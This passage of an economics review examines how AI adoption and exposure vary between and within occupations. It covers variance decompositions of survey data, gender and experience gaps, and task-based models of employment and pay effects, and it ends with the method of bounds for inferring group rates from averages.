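where Y is the employment outcome, SD(M) is the standard deviation of the score, r is the correlation between the score and true exposure, and the true effect is also per standard deviation. Since r cannot be more than 1, errors in the score can only make the estimate too small. The largest estimate, −0.222, would then be a minimum for the size of the true effect, yet it lies outside the range of 0.01 to 0.14.

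The original estimate can be an upper limit only if platform selection makes estimates too large. That could happen if the occupations with the most Claude users lost jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a slump in technology hiring. But then the score would be related to another cause of employment changes, which the theory assumes doesn't happen, and dividing by ψ might not remove the bias. The ranges show how much two calculations differ, but they don't reliably contain AI's effect on employment.

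### Better data on users

One reason Yin and Ogut couldn't estimate θ is that the survey they used records AI use in eleven broad categories, which don't match O*NET's task list. The newer survey by Bick and colleagues solves this problem by using O*NET's own activities, but it has no data on working time.

*Who Uses AI?* appeared in May 2026. By mid-June, the research index EconPapers listed no works citing it, and there is no sign of a published reply from the researchers who built the Anthropic and Microsoft measures. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) does separate enterprise traffic from chat and Cowork conversations. Its survey of Claude users could show their actual occupations and the tasks they bring to Claude, but not how their work compares with that of colleagues who use another chatbot or none.

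## How much do workers in the same occupation differ?

Chat logs leave out workers who don't use AI, so they cannot show how much AI use differs among workers in the same occupation. A survey of the whole workforce can, because it covers both users and non-users. To interpret such a survey, we first need to separate differences between occupations from differences within them.

### Splitting the variance

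Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Across all workers, it is always the sum of two parts. The variance between occupations comes from differences between their averages, and the variance within occupations comes from workers' distances from their own occupation's average. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone uses AI at work, the sum is

p(1 − p) = Σₒ λₒ(pₒ − p)² + Σₒ λₒpₒ(1 − pₒ)

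Here p is the adoption rate among all workers, pₒ is the rate in occupation o, and λₒ is that occupation's share of workers. The first term on the right is the between-occupation part, and the second is the within-occupation part.

Suppose two occupations have 100 workers each, and 66 workers use AI in the first and 24 in the second. The overall adoption rate is 45%, so the total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Each occupation's rate is 21 percentage points from the overall rate, so the variance between occupations is 0.21² = 0.0441. The variance within occupations is the average of 0.66 × 0.34 and 0.24 × 0.76, which is 0.2034. Occupation therefore accounts for 0.0441 / 0.2475, or 18%, of the total variance.

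This share is η² in Robinson's equation. It is also the R² of a regression that estimates a separate average for each occupation, and researchers often say that occupation "explains" that much of the variation. In this example, the share is only 18%, even though people in one occupation are nearly three times as likely to use AI as people in the other. The share could reach 100% only if every occupation had an adoption rate of either 0% or 100%.

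### The Real-Time Population Survey

Bick and colleagues use the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020 and shares many questions with the Current Population Survey. They added questions about work activities in August 2025 and repeated them in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. About 5,000 people answered each time, including people without jobs.

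Workers typed in their job title and picked an occupation from the suggestions. If none fitted, they chose from five that an algorithm proposed. They answered a yes-or-no question about whether they used generative AI for their job. Separate questions covered the ten activities listed for their occupation. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their job.

A worker's detailed occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in whether they use AI (adjusted R², which corrects for the fit that a large number of categories can produce by chance). In about 40% of occupations, weighted by size, between 20% and 50% of workers use AI.

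### What 17.6% means

It would be easy to conclude from this figure that occupation hardly matters. But with an adoption rate of 45%, the total variance is again 0.2475, and the spread between occupations is

variance between occupations = 0.176 × 0.2475 = 0.0436

standard deviation = √0.0436 = 0.209, or about 21 percentage points

An occupation one standard deviation above the average therefore has an adoption rate of about 66%, and one that far below it has a rate of about 24%, as in the invented pair. Bick and colleagues publish the distribution of adoption rates across occupations in ten-point bands, and the midpoints of those bands also have a standard deviation of 21 points.

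Occupation is nevertheless a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI. If you pick two workers at random from the whole workforce, there is a 49.5% chance (2 × 0.2475) that one uses AI and the other doesn't. If you pick both from the same occupation, the chance is still 41% on average.

Exposure scores predict individual workers' AI adoption less well than occupation itself does. Of the six scores that Bick and colleagues tested, the one from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) best predicted occupations' adoption rates. Its correlation with those rates was 0.73, so it could predict more than half of the variation between occupations. Everyone in an occupation has the same score, so Robinson's equation reduces to r = η<sub>Y</sub>r<sub>E</sub>. This gives a correlation of √0.176 × 0.73 = 0.31 for individual workers, or an R² of about 9%. The R² in the survey is 8.6%.

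Mistakes in people's answers make occupation look less important than it is. If one worker in twenty gave the wrong answer about using AI, whatever their occupation, the gaps between occupations would shrink by a tenth and the true share would be about 22% instead of 17.6%. Putting workers in the wrong occupation would have a similar effect, and this is a real risk because about 60% of workers did not choose one of the initial suggestions. People who don't notice AI built into other software could raise or lower the figure, depending on where they work. The limit of ten activities doesn't affect the figure, because the question was about the job as a whole.

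### Tasks and individuals

In the office of ten workers and ten tasks, three patterns of use gave the same 40% average. If everyone used AI for the same four tasks, differences between tasks would explain all the variation in use. If four workers used AI for every task and the other six used it for none, differences between workers would explain all of it. If each worker used AI for a different set of four tasks, with four workers using it for each task, neither kind of difference would explain any of it.

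Bick and colleagues ran this comparison on 55,634 pairs of a worker and a detailed work activity, using people who perform at least two of the activities on their list.

| What the regression takes into account | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| The activity | 11.2% |
| The activity and the worker's education, race, sex and age | 12.7% |
| The activity and the individual worker | 44.0% |

As with occupations, adoption can differ considerably between activities even though these differences account for only 11% of the variance. Judging by the published distribution, the average activity has an adoption rate of about 20%, which implies a standard deviation between activities of about 13 percentage points. But workers are clearly far from all using AI for the same tasks, and adoption depends much more on the worker than on the activity.

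Part of the rise to 44% reflects differences between occupations, which the individual part includes because each worker has only one occupation. Occupation alone explains 11.1% of the variation in use at this level, in a slightly larger sample. If activity and occupation together explain no more than the sum of their separate shares, about half of the 44% must come from differences among workers in the same occupation.

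Much of the individual part is simply the division between people who use AI at work and people who don't, since a non-user has a zero for every activity. Suppose that 45% of workers account for all the use, and that users and non-users perform equally many of the listed activities. For the average to be 20%, users must use AI for about 44% of their activities. The division then accounts for

0.45 × 0.55 × 0.44² / (0.20 × 0.80) = 30%

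of the variance. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the largest difference between individuals is whether they use AI at all.

The survey shows everyone in an occupation the same list of at most ten activities, so it misses unusual duties, on which colleagues may differ most. Someone who ticks boxes freely will also look like a heavy user of AI for every activity, which inflates the part explained by the individual. The 56% that neither activity nor individual explains includes careless answers as well as differences in which activities colleagues use AI for.

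### Does experience with AI carry over?

Workers may differ so much because learning to use AI takes the most effort the first time. People who have used AI for longer use it for about 0.4 more activities, which fits this idea, but may also be because early adopters are more enthusiastic. Bick and colleagues therefore look for differences in experience that don't come from the worker's own enthusiasm.

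Suppose two workers both schedule meetings. The first also prepares reports and analyses data, activities for which half of other workers use AI. The second also orders supplies and greets visitors, activities for which a tenth of other workers use it. Whatever their attitudes to AI, the first has more reason to learn to use it. If experience with AI carries over to other tasks, the first should also be more likely to use it for scheduling.

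To apply this reasoning to a given activity, Bick and colleagues predict each person's AI use from how often other workers use AI for that person's other intermediate work activities. Among workers in the same broad occupational group, they estimate that using AI for an extra 10% of one's other activities raises the chance of using it for the given activity by 5.4 percentage points. Without controlling for occupation, the estimate is 7.0 points.

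The estimates measure learning only if the mix of people's activities within a broad occupational group is unrelated to their underlying willingness to use AI. That assumption fails if people who like new software volunteer for data analysis, or if managers assign them to it. People's use of AI could also spread across tasks without learning, for example if an employer buys AI licences because its staff write a lot of reports, and the staff then use AI for everything.

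On the same assumption about people's mix of activities, workers who use AI on the job are 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work than those who don't. An employer's licence is unlikely to explain this gap, but it could arise because enthusiasts choose AI-friendly work.

Evidence about workers in the same detailed occupation is much weaker. When Bick and colleagues compare only these workers, the estimate falls from 5.4 points to 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5.4 to 8.0. The workers do such similar activities that the method has little to compare, and Bick and colleagues call the estimate unreliable. These data don't establish that workers in the same occupation differ because experience carries over, though it may well do so.

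### Gender, age and education

Adding education, race, sex and age to activity raises the share of variation explained by only 1.5 percentage points. Gaps between demographic groups can still be large. In the 2024 European survey behind *From Exposure to Adoption*, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI at work. The women's rate is 30% lower, yet gender accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance in who uses AI.

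Differences in occupation explain less than half of this gap, which is still 4.0 percentage points among workers in the same two-digit occupation with similar education, industries and task content. The gap is concentrated in occupations where AI is most useful. Men are 7.5 points more likely than women to use AI in the fifth of occupations most exposed to it, while there is no clear difference in the least exposed fifth.

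Two-digit occupations are broad, so men and women in the same one may still do different jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) addressed this more directly by linking a survey of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. According to *From Exposure to Adoption*, the share who had used generative AI in their jobs was 16 percentage points lower among women than among men. The difference remained when Humlum and Vestergaard compared co-workers in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. Women more often said they needed training, while men who didn't use AI more often blamed their employer's restrictions.

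These gaps may be closing. Most of the European interviews took place in the first half of 2024, and *From Exposure to Adoption* cites later cross-national research that found much smaller gender differences by late 2025.

Younger workers and graduates are also more likely to use AI. In the European data, the gap in AI use between graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation is wider in more exposed occupations. So are the gaps between people whose work involves more and less problem-solving, and between employees with more and less say in workplace decisions. These are all correlations. Having a say at work may make it easier to try new tools, or people who have a say may be the kind who would try them anyway.

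German research points in a similar direction. Arntz and colleagues (2026) found that education and job complexity were the strongest individual predictors of AI use. Lindenlaub and colleagues (2026) linked a 2024 survey of German workers to administrative records and found, as Bick and colleagues report, that exposure scores predict adoption only moderately well across occupations. They explain the gaps between exposure and adoption with a model in which people don't adopt AI if they are still better at the work than AI is, or if AI is costly to use. The model concerns differences between occupations, but the same reasoning could apply to two colleagues with very different levels of skill.

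Colleagues who use AI may also use it in different ways. In its 2026 survey of Claude users, Anthropic compared men and women within fairly broad occupational groups (SOC minor groups). The share of sessions in which people handed a task over to Claude was 7.3 percentage points lower among women. Observed exposure gives these sessions twice the weight of collaborative ones, so a score built only from women's sessions would be lower even if it covered the same tasks. But women made up only 12% of the sample, and women who use Claude may not be typical of women in their occupations.

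### Different work under one job title

Some workers in the same occupation differ in their AI use because they do different work. O*NET cannot be used to measure these differences because it has one task list for each occupation. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) instead used a survey in which American workers described their own jobs, including the length of the longest document they typically read and how much of the day they spent on physical tasks. They combined the answers into measures of abstract, routine and manual work.

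Detailed occupation correlated at 0.60 to 0.79 with these answers and measures, so it explained 36% to 62% of the variation. The true shares are lower, because with 1,333 workers in 241 occupations, separate averages for each occupation would explain about 18% of the variation even if the answers were random. Correcting for this gives about 22% to 54%. Careless answers could account for some of the remaining variation, but not all, because Autor and Handel found that workers' answers predicted differences in pay within occupations. Workers in the same occupation were therefore doing substantially different work a decade before ChatGPT.

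British government job adverts show how such differences could affect exposure to AI. *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the study, used a language model to extract tasks from 193,497 civil service adverts and rate each task's exposure. The 2026 revision, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, covers 283,484 adverts and 2.7 million tasks. It averages eight models' ratings to estimate how much of each task current AI could do. The next table breaks down the variance in the revised data, treating the job in each advert as one role. The standard deviations are calculated from the shares and the total variance of 0.0221.

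| Source of variation in exposure | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the same role | 65.3% | 12 points |
| Roles with the same profession, grade and department | 21.3% | 7 points |
| Departments, within the same profession and grade | 9.4% | 5 points |
| Professions and grades | 4.0% | 3 points |

The 65% arises because most jobs combine tasks that AI could do with tasks that it couldn't. It would be just as large if everyone had the same job, so it doesn't measure differences between workers. Differences between roles within the same profession and grade account for about 31% of the variance, and differences between professions and grades account for 4%. The survey's figure of 17.6% for occupation doesn't include task-level variation, so the closest equivalent here is the share of the variance between roles that profession and grade explain, about 11%.

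That figure may understate how much a detailed occupational classification would explain, because the civil service has only 28 named professions and 37% of adverts in the first version of the study came under "other". The results also depend on the method. Ledingham and colleagues concluded in the first version that junior roles were more exposed than senior ones, but in the revision average exposure varied only from 30% to 37% across grades.

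More importantly, the study concerns advertised tasks, not AI use. Adverts describe what a manager expects a new recruit to do, and two managers may describe the same job differently. The models then rate what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Two civil servants whose adverts both score 40% could still differ completely in their use of AI, with one using it all day and the other never. The study adds a source of variation that the survey by Bick and colleagues largely misses, but it cannot show how much co-workers differ in their use of AI.

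### Workers' reports and occupation scores

In its survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all". People in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to choose higher bands.

Claude users' estimates of what AI could do exceeded their occupations' observed exposure, and Anthropic suggests that differences between colleagues' tasks may be one reason. But the two measures would probably disagree even if all colleagues were identical, because observed exposure depends on recorded use. The gap shows that an occupation's score is a poor estimate of what its Claude users think AI can do, but it doesn't measure how much those users differ from one another.

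Workers with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. They may have taken on duties that their junior colleagues don't have, although some of the difference may be because experienced people hold different kinds of jobs.

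The survey probably understates how much workers in the same occupation differ in their use of AI. Anthropic invited only Claude users and excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. The sample therefore leaves out people who never use AI, and in the data from Bick and colleagues, the largest difference between individuals seems to be whether they use AI at all.

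## Why can two occupations with the same average be affected differently?

An occupation's average exposure can be a good guide to AI's overall effect on it, even when exposure varies widely across tasks and workers. If AI saves an hour for every hour of work it takes over, the total time saved depends only on average exposure. The average becomes a poor guide when effects don't add up in this way, and recent economic models give several reasons why they might not.

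Two hypothetical occupations each have ten tasks that take up equal shares of a 40-hour week. In one, the even occupation, AI can do 30% of the work in every task. In the other, the concentrated occupation, AI can do all the work in three tasks and none in the other seven. Both have an average exposure of 30%.

### When the average is enough

If f(x) is AI's effect on a task with exposure x, and task t has exposure xₜ and takes up a share wₜ of working time, the total effect on the occupation is Σₜ wₜf(xₜ). When f is a straight line through zero, f(x) = bx, the total is b Σₜ wₜxₜ, which is b times the average exposure. AI would then save each worker 12 hours a week in both occupations, and seven people could do the work of ten.

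If employers instead pay for AI only where it can do at least half of a task, the occupation with evenly spread exposure will not use it at all, while the one with concentrated exposure will still save 12 hours. How exposure is distributed among workers can matter in the same way. If employers cut a job only when AI can do nearly all of its work, ten workers who are each 30% exposed will keep their jobs, but three will lose theirs if those three are fully exposed and the other seven are not exposed at all.

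Adding up AI's effects on individual tasks to get its effect on an occupation also assumes that the effect on one task doesn't depend on what happens to the others. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) use occupational averages to compare the exposure of 141 countries, but they acknowledge that averaging over tasks may wrongly imply that production is additive in this way.

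### Moving time to other tasks

One reason tasks affect each other is that workers can move their time between them. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model workers who divide their time among tasks to earn as much as possible. AI competes with them in some tasks and lowers what their labour earns there, so they shift towards the rest. Each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. In their model, a worker's earnings are

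W = (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ<sup>1/β</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

Here aⱼ is the importance weight of task j, with all weights adding up to 1, and vⱼ is what labour on that task earns. The parameter β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the returns to extra time fall. The lower β is, the more workers gain by moving their time between tasks.

Suppose that workers in both occupations start with earnings of 100 and that AI lowers what labour earns on each task by that task's exposure.

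| How easily time moves | Even occupation | Concentrated occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (β = 1) | 70 | 70 |
| Moderately (β = ½) | 70 | 84 |
| Freely (β close to 0) | 70 | 100 |

The average is enough to predict the effect only in the first row. In the second row, workers in the concentrated occupation spend 43% more time on each of the seven remaining tasks, which produces about 20% more. Workers in the even occupation gain nothing by shifting time between tasks because AI competes with them equally in every task.

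In the full model, better-paid jobs attract more workers, so employment follows earnings. For small changes, the growth of an occupation's employment in a firm is approximately

Δ log N ≈ ζη<sub>m</sub>m + (ζ/2β)η<sub>o</sub>²C + firm effects + economy-wide effects

with m = Σⱼ aⱼεⱼ and C = Σⱼ aⱼ(εⱼ − m)².

- εⱼ is the improvement in technology that can replace labour in task j.
- m is the average improvement, and C is its concentration, measured as a variance.
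- ζ measures how strongly workers respond to pay.
- η<sub>m</sub> is negative if AI can replace labour within a task more easily than the firm can replace one occupation's output with another's.
- η<sub>o</sub> measures how much an improvement in one task changes what labour earns there relative to other tasks. It is squared, so concentration never lowers employment in this formula.

If we use exposure in place of ε, the mean m is 0.3 in both occupations. The variance C is zero in the even occupation and 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 in the concentrated one.

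Concentration is more sensitive than the average to how researchers group tasks, so a coarse task list can make a concentrated occupation look almost even. Suppose researchers merge the concentrated occupation's ten tasks into five pairs. The average is still 0.3, but C falls to 0.16 if two of the exposed tasks form a pair, and to 0.06 if each exposed task is paired with an unexposed one.

### Employment from 2014 to 2023

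To test the model, Hampole and colleagues used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job adverts from publicly traded US firms. They looked for employees who build AI applications for their own firm and had a language model extract what each application does. One JP Morgan employee's profile, for instance, described an application that forecasts risk and fraud in lending. They found more than a million applications.

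A task counts as exposed to an AI application if the similarity between their descriptions is in the top 5% of all task-application pairs. The task's exposure in a firm is the share of the firm's AI applications that match it, so the same occupation can have different exposure at JP Morgan and at Walmart. Hampole and colleagues calculated the average and concentration of task exposure for each occupation in each firm, and scaled both by the number of AI applications the firm had.

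A simple comparison could mislead because firms choose where to use AI, perhaps in occupations where staff are scarce. Hampole and colleagues therefore also used the universities each firm had hired from in 2005–2009 to predict its AI adoption. State Street, for example, hired mainly in New England, and BNY Mellon in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If the universities one bank usually hired from later produced more AI specialists, that bank could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its current staffing. They used data from other firms to identify the tasks AI would affect.

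The table shows how employment in an occupation within a firm changed over the next five years.

| One standard deviation more of | Simple regression | Using hiring links and other firms' data |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure | −5.7% to −8.7% | −10.4% to −15.6% |
| Concentration | +1.3% to +1.9% | +7.5% to +9.1% |
| The firm's AI adoption | +10% to +11% | almost +20% |

The signs match the model, but the size of the concentration effect is uncertain because the second method's estimate is roughly five times as large. Hampole and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement error in the simple regression. Average exposure and concentration are also correlated (0.67), so pairs of jobs with the same average but very different concentration are less common than the example might suggest.

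Job adverts provide indirect evidence that work moves between tasks. When a task was one standard deviation more exposed, the firm's adverts mentioned related skills about 2% less over five years, relative to other tasks in the same occupation.

The last row of the table shows the third channel, firm growth. Firms that adopted more AI grew faster and hired more people, including in exposed occupations, and this can outweigh the effect of exposure. Hampole and colleagues estimate that AI raised employment in legal occupations by 7.6% relative to the average occupation, because legal workers had little direct exposure and worked for firms that grew. Food preparation and serving also had little exposure, but its employment fell by 4.6% on the same measure, largely because its employers rarely adopted AI. Direct exposure lowered employment in the best-paid occupations by about 7%, but the other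 two channels turned this into a net gain of about 3%.

All these figures are relative, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The sample also excludes computing occupations, and the AI studied is mostly predictive software from before ChatGPT. The results are good evidence that the distribution of exposure has mattered, but the effect sizes may not apply to language models, which affect different tasks.

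### Patents since 1850

Much older technologies show a similar pattern. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared US patents with the tasks in each census occupation. Official task lists don't go back far enough, so they had a language model with web search write a list of about 14 tasks for every occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly all of an operator's work, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists and leaves them more time for their other tasks.

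A one standard deviation increase in average exposure was associated with employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over a decade, while the same increase in concentration was associated with growth 6 to 7 points higher. Results were similar when Schmidt and colleagues predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, which makes it less likely that inventors were simply responding to labour shortages.

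These effects are moderate compared with the usual variation in occupational growth, which has a standard deviation of about 75% over a decade. They are close to zero between 1880 and 1920. Technology may have complemented labour more in those years, immigration was changing the supply of workers, and census categories were less consistent. In later periods, the benefit of concentration was especially large for the youngest workers already in an occupation, who may have found it easier to change what they did.

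This study uses one figure per occupation and has no data on which firms adopted a technology. It supports the idea that concentration reduces the effect of automation, but it can't confirm that this happens because workers shift their time to other tasks.

### When one weak task spoils the rest

In the model of Hampole and colleagues, two jobs in the same firm with the same average and the same concentration face the same change in demand. In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), the change can differ between two such jobs. The quality of a worker's output is the product of the quality of every task, so one bad task reduces the value of all the others. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

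Suppose that quality starts at 1 for all ten tasks in the concentrated occupation, and that 10% more time on a task raises its quality by about 1%. AI takes over three tasks and does them as well as the worker did. The other seven each get 43% more time, and their quality rises to 1.036. The product of all ten qualities is then 1.036⁷ = 1.28, so the worker's output is worth 28% more. If extra attention made no difference to the remaining tasks, the exposure score would be the same, but the output would be worth no more than before and the employer might prefer to cut hours.

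The quality of the AI matters more here too. If the AI does the three tasks at only 90% of the worker's quality, average quality over all ten tasks falls by just 3%. But the product is 0.9³ × 1.28 = 0.94, so the employer is better off not using AI for these tasks unless the saving in labour makes up for the loss.

The gain in this calculation depends on whether the work left to people is a bottleneck that improves with attention, not on whether AI use is concentrated in particular tasks. If AI did 30% of the steps in every task, and the qualities of the steps multiplied in the same way, the even occupation would also gain 28%. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that average exposure overstates displacement when tasks are complements, and that pay can rise as long as automation is partial. They also predict that firms may need to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the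 return to automating another. They derive these results from theory and do not estimate what has happened to jobs.

### When tasks form a chain

The order of tasks can matter as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, consider a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as a single chain, and the data scientist checks only the report. Because the chain is checked only once, adding a step requires no further check, but it makes failure more likely.

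Suppose that in the concentrated occupation, each task takes an hour by hand, a check takes 40 minutes, and AI gets each task right 90% of the time. If a check finds a mistake, the AI tries again and the worker checks again. When the three exposed tasks follow one another, one check covers all three. All three succeed 0.9³ = 73% of the time, so checking takes 40/0.73 = 55 minutes on average, compared with three hours to do the tasks by hand. When other work separates the three tasks, each needs its own checks, which take 3 × 40/0.9 = 133 minutes on average. The saving falls from 125 minutes to 47, although the average exposure and its concentration are the same.

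The even occupation might save no time, because AI could take over only 18 minutes of each task and a check would take 40 minutes. Improvements in AI may also have no effect at first and a large effect later. Raising the success rate from 40% to 50% would have no effect, because at 50% checking would take longer than doing the work by hand, even if the three tasks were adjacent.

Employers may also give AI a step that a person does better, to avoid an extra check in the middle of a chain of steps. Models that consider each task separately don't account for this. Demirer and colleagues suggest that lecturing should benefit more from AI than tutoring, because lecturers prepare research, slides and examples together before a lecture, while tutors alternate such work with answering a student's questions.

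One test of the model had GPT put each occupation's O*NET tasks in order, then matched the tasks to the AI use recorded in the Anthropic Economic Index. Tasks that people did with AI tended to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, people used AI for fewer of those tasks where they were more scattered. Similar tasks in different occupations were also more likely to involve AI where the neighbouring tasks did.

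The last comparison is the most persuasive because it accounts for some tasks suiting AI better than others. But neighbouring tasks often concern the same subject, and a classifier that confuses them could make AI use look more clustered than it is. The task order is also an estimate of a typical workflow generated by GPT, not a record of one. Demirer and colleagues examine patterns of AI use here, so they have not shown that chains change employment or pay.

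### Colleagues with different skills

So far, everyone in an occupation has been equally good at its tasks. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker's pay depends on skill in each task, weighted by the share of time the occupation requires for it:

log pay = μ + Σₜ Aₜsₜ

Here μ is common to everyone in the occupation, Aₜ is the time share of task t, and sₜ is the worker's skill at it, also on a log scale. When AI takes over some tasks, the worker's time goes to the others in proportion to their old shares. If the automated tasks made up a share A* of the job, the change in log pay is

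change in μ + A* × (average skill in the remaining tasks − average skill in the automated tasks)

Suppose two workers in the concentrated occupation both earn $30 an hour. Anna is 0.4 better on the log scale, or about 49% more productive, at the three exposed tasks than at the other seven. Ben is better at the other seven by the same amount. If μ stays the same, automation changes Anna's log pay by 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12 and Ben's by +0.12. Anna's pay falls to $26.60 and Ben's rises to $33.80.

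In the even occupation, AI takes the same proportion of every task, so the time shares don't change and neither do the two workers' relative positions. Any change in μ affects them equally. Both occupations have the same 30% average, but only the uneven one has winners and losers.

Average pay in the concentrated occupation can also be misleading. If the occupation starts with five Annas and five Bens, and the Annas leave for other jobs while five newcomers with Ben's skills replace them, average pay rises from $30 to $33.80. But the Annas, who were half of the original workers, have lost their old advantage. In Freund and Mann's 2025 projections, average pay rises in the most exposed occupations largely because of such changes in who works there.

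Nobody records people's skill at each task, so Freund and Mann inferred it from people's jobs and wages over their careers. For example, someone may have worked as a software engineer, who mostly codes, and as an economist, who codes and writes. Their wage in the first job indicates their coding skill, and their wage in the second then helps to reveal their writing skill. Freund and Mann used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 clusters and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each cluster.

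Freund and Mann assume that AI automates a share of each cluster of tasks, equal to the share that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they project that average pay will change by between about −1% and +3% across the pay distribution, with low earners gaining most. Individual outcomes vary much more. In their graph, changes in workers' prospects, a measure that takes account of pay in the other occupations open to them, range from roughly a 33% loss to a 22% gain. They project that moderate exposure helps workers on average and high exposure harms them.

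Freund and Mann's projections of who loses changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of their model. The 2025 version held the prices of occupations' output fixed. Its main losers were people who were good at processing information and left office jobs, while those who stayed to do more coordination and customer service gained. The 2026 version lets prices adjust, and the largest gains and losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some of the losers stay because AI has also lowered what they could earn in similar jobs. Both versions show large differences within occupations, so that result is more credible than the projection for any particular group.

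These figures are conditional projections, not estimates of how AI has changed pay. They are based on ratings of what early language models could do and on the assumption that workers' skills don't change. If Anna could learn to do the other seven tasks as well as Ben, her loss would be temporary.

### The expert part or the routine part

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that pay can depend on whether AI takes over the more or the less expert part of a job. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) explain why employment may move in the opposite direction from pay. In Gans's account in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accounting clerks who no longer do routine bookkeeping spend more of their time on exceptions, problems and clients. Fewer people are qualified for the remaining job, so pay can rise while employment falls. If software instead removes the most demanding part, pay can fall while employment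 rises.

Suppose two versions of the concentrated occupation differ only in which three tasks AI takes over. They have the same average exposure and the same concentration, but pay and employment could move in opposite directions. This could happen because, in Autor and Thompson's mechanism, AI changes how many people can do the work. In Hampole and colleagues' model, AI instead changes the demand for an occupation, so pay and employment rise or fall together.

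Their evidence comes from earlier automation and, according to Freund and Mann, helps explain why pay often rose in routine-intensive occupations even as employment in them fell. Freund and Mann's own model has no ranking of workers by expertise, so Anna can lose and Ben can gain even if the tasks they are good at are equally difficult.

Both models hold the boundaries of a job fixed, but an employer may redraw them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that firms may keep a senior job intact and eliminate the junior role that included the automated task. If the prices of expertise stay the same, pay then changes with the most expert task in the redrawn job. An occupation's old task list can't show whether employers have redrawn its jobs.

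### How to tell the models apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, even in the same occupation. But they have different implications for two jobs with the same average exposure, and researchers could check each one.

| Model | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hampole and colleagues | Workers move time to less exposed tasks, and jobs where they can do so lose fewer posts | Employment estimates, mostly from before generative AI |
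| Gans and Goldfarb | The remaining work gets better, and pay rises most where it is a bottleneck | Theory |
| Demirer and colleagues | Jobs with the same exposed tasks save more time when those tasks are adjacent | Patterns in recorded Claude use |
| Freund and Mann | Colleagues' pay diverges according to what each was good at beforehand | Projections from a model fitted to past careers |
| Autor and Thompson | Pay and employment move in opposite directions, depending on the expertise of the automated tasks | Estimates from earlier automation |

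Payroll records could help test the last row if researchers also knew which tasks AI had taken over. On their own, they cannot test the other rows, because they don't show how workers divide their time between tasks. Gans recommends combining exposure scores with records of time spent on each task before and after adoption, measures of the quality of the remaining work, and job adverts that show new specialist roles.

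The most useful study would follow people in the same detailed occupation at several employers, starting before those employers introduce AI. It would need each person's hours by task, the order in which they do the work, its quality, and their pay, including for those who leave. If the data left out people who leave, Anna's departure would look like a rise in wages. Records of skill before adoption are just as important, since a year of doing a task with AI may make someone better or worse at it.

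Such data are scarce. Lee (2026), in *Position*, points out that many records of AI use belong to companies, while government surveys contain little detail about tasks and workflows. A firm could collect much of the missing data by introducing AI in some teams before others, especially if it chose the first teams at random.

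## What can be learned about workers from occupational averages alone?

Researchers without records on individual workers can still learn something about them from averages. Suppose an economist knows that 45% of an occupation's workers use AI and that 30% of its workers are junior, but not how many of the juniors use AI. Election analysts have long faced the same problem because the secret ballot hides how each group voted. They developed many of the methods for dealing with it.

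### The method of bounds

Call everyone who isn't junior a senior. Write x for the junior share of the workforce, J for the adoption rate among juniors and S for the rate among seniors. The occupation's adoption rate A is then

A = xJ + (1 − x)S

This is the accounting identity from the pay example, applied to adoption. Solving it for J gives

J = [A − (1 − x)S] / x

The senior rate cannot be below 0 or above 1. J is therefore highest if no senior uses AI and lowest if every senior does. Since J must also lie between 0 and 1,

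max(0, [A − (1 − x)] / x) ≤ J ≤ min(1, A / x)

Duncan and Davis published these limits in 1953. They hold whatever the workers are like, and the two averages alone cannot narrow them.

| Junior share | Occupation's adoption rate | Possible adoption rate among juniors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0% to 33% |
| 30% | 45% | 0% to 100% |
| 30% | 80% | 33% to 100% |
| 70% | 45% | 21% to 64% |

An occupation might have 100 workers, 30 junior and 70 senior. If 80 workers use AI, at least ten of them must be junior, because there are only 70 seniors. If only ten workers use AI, at most ten juniors do. But if 45 workers use it, they could include all 30 juniors or none.

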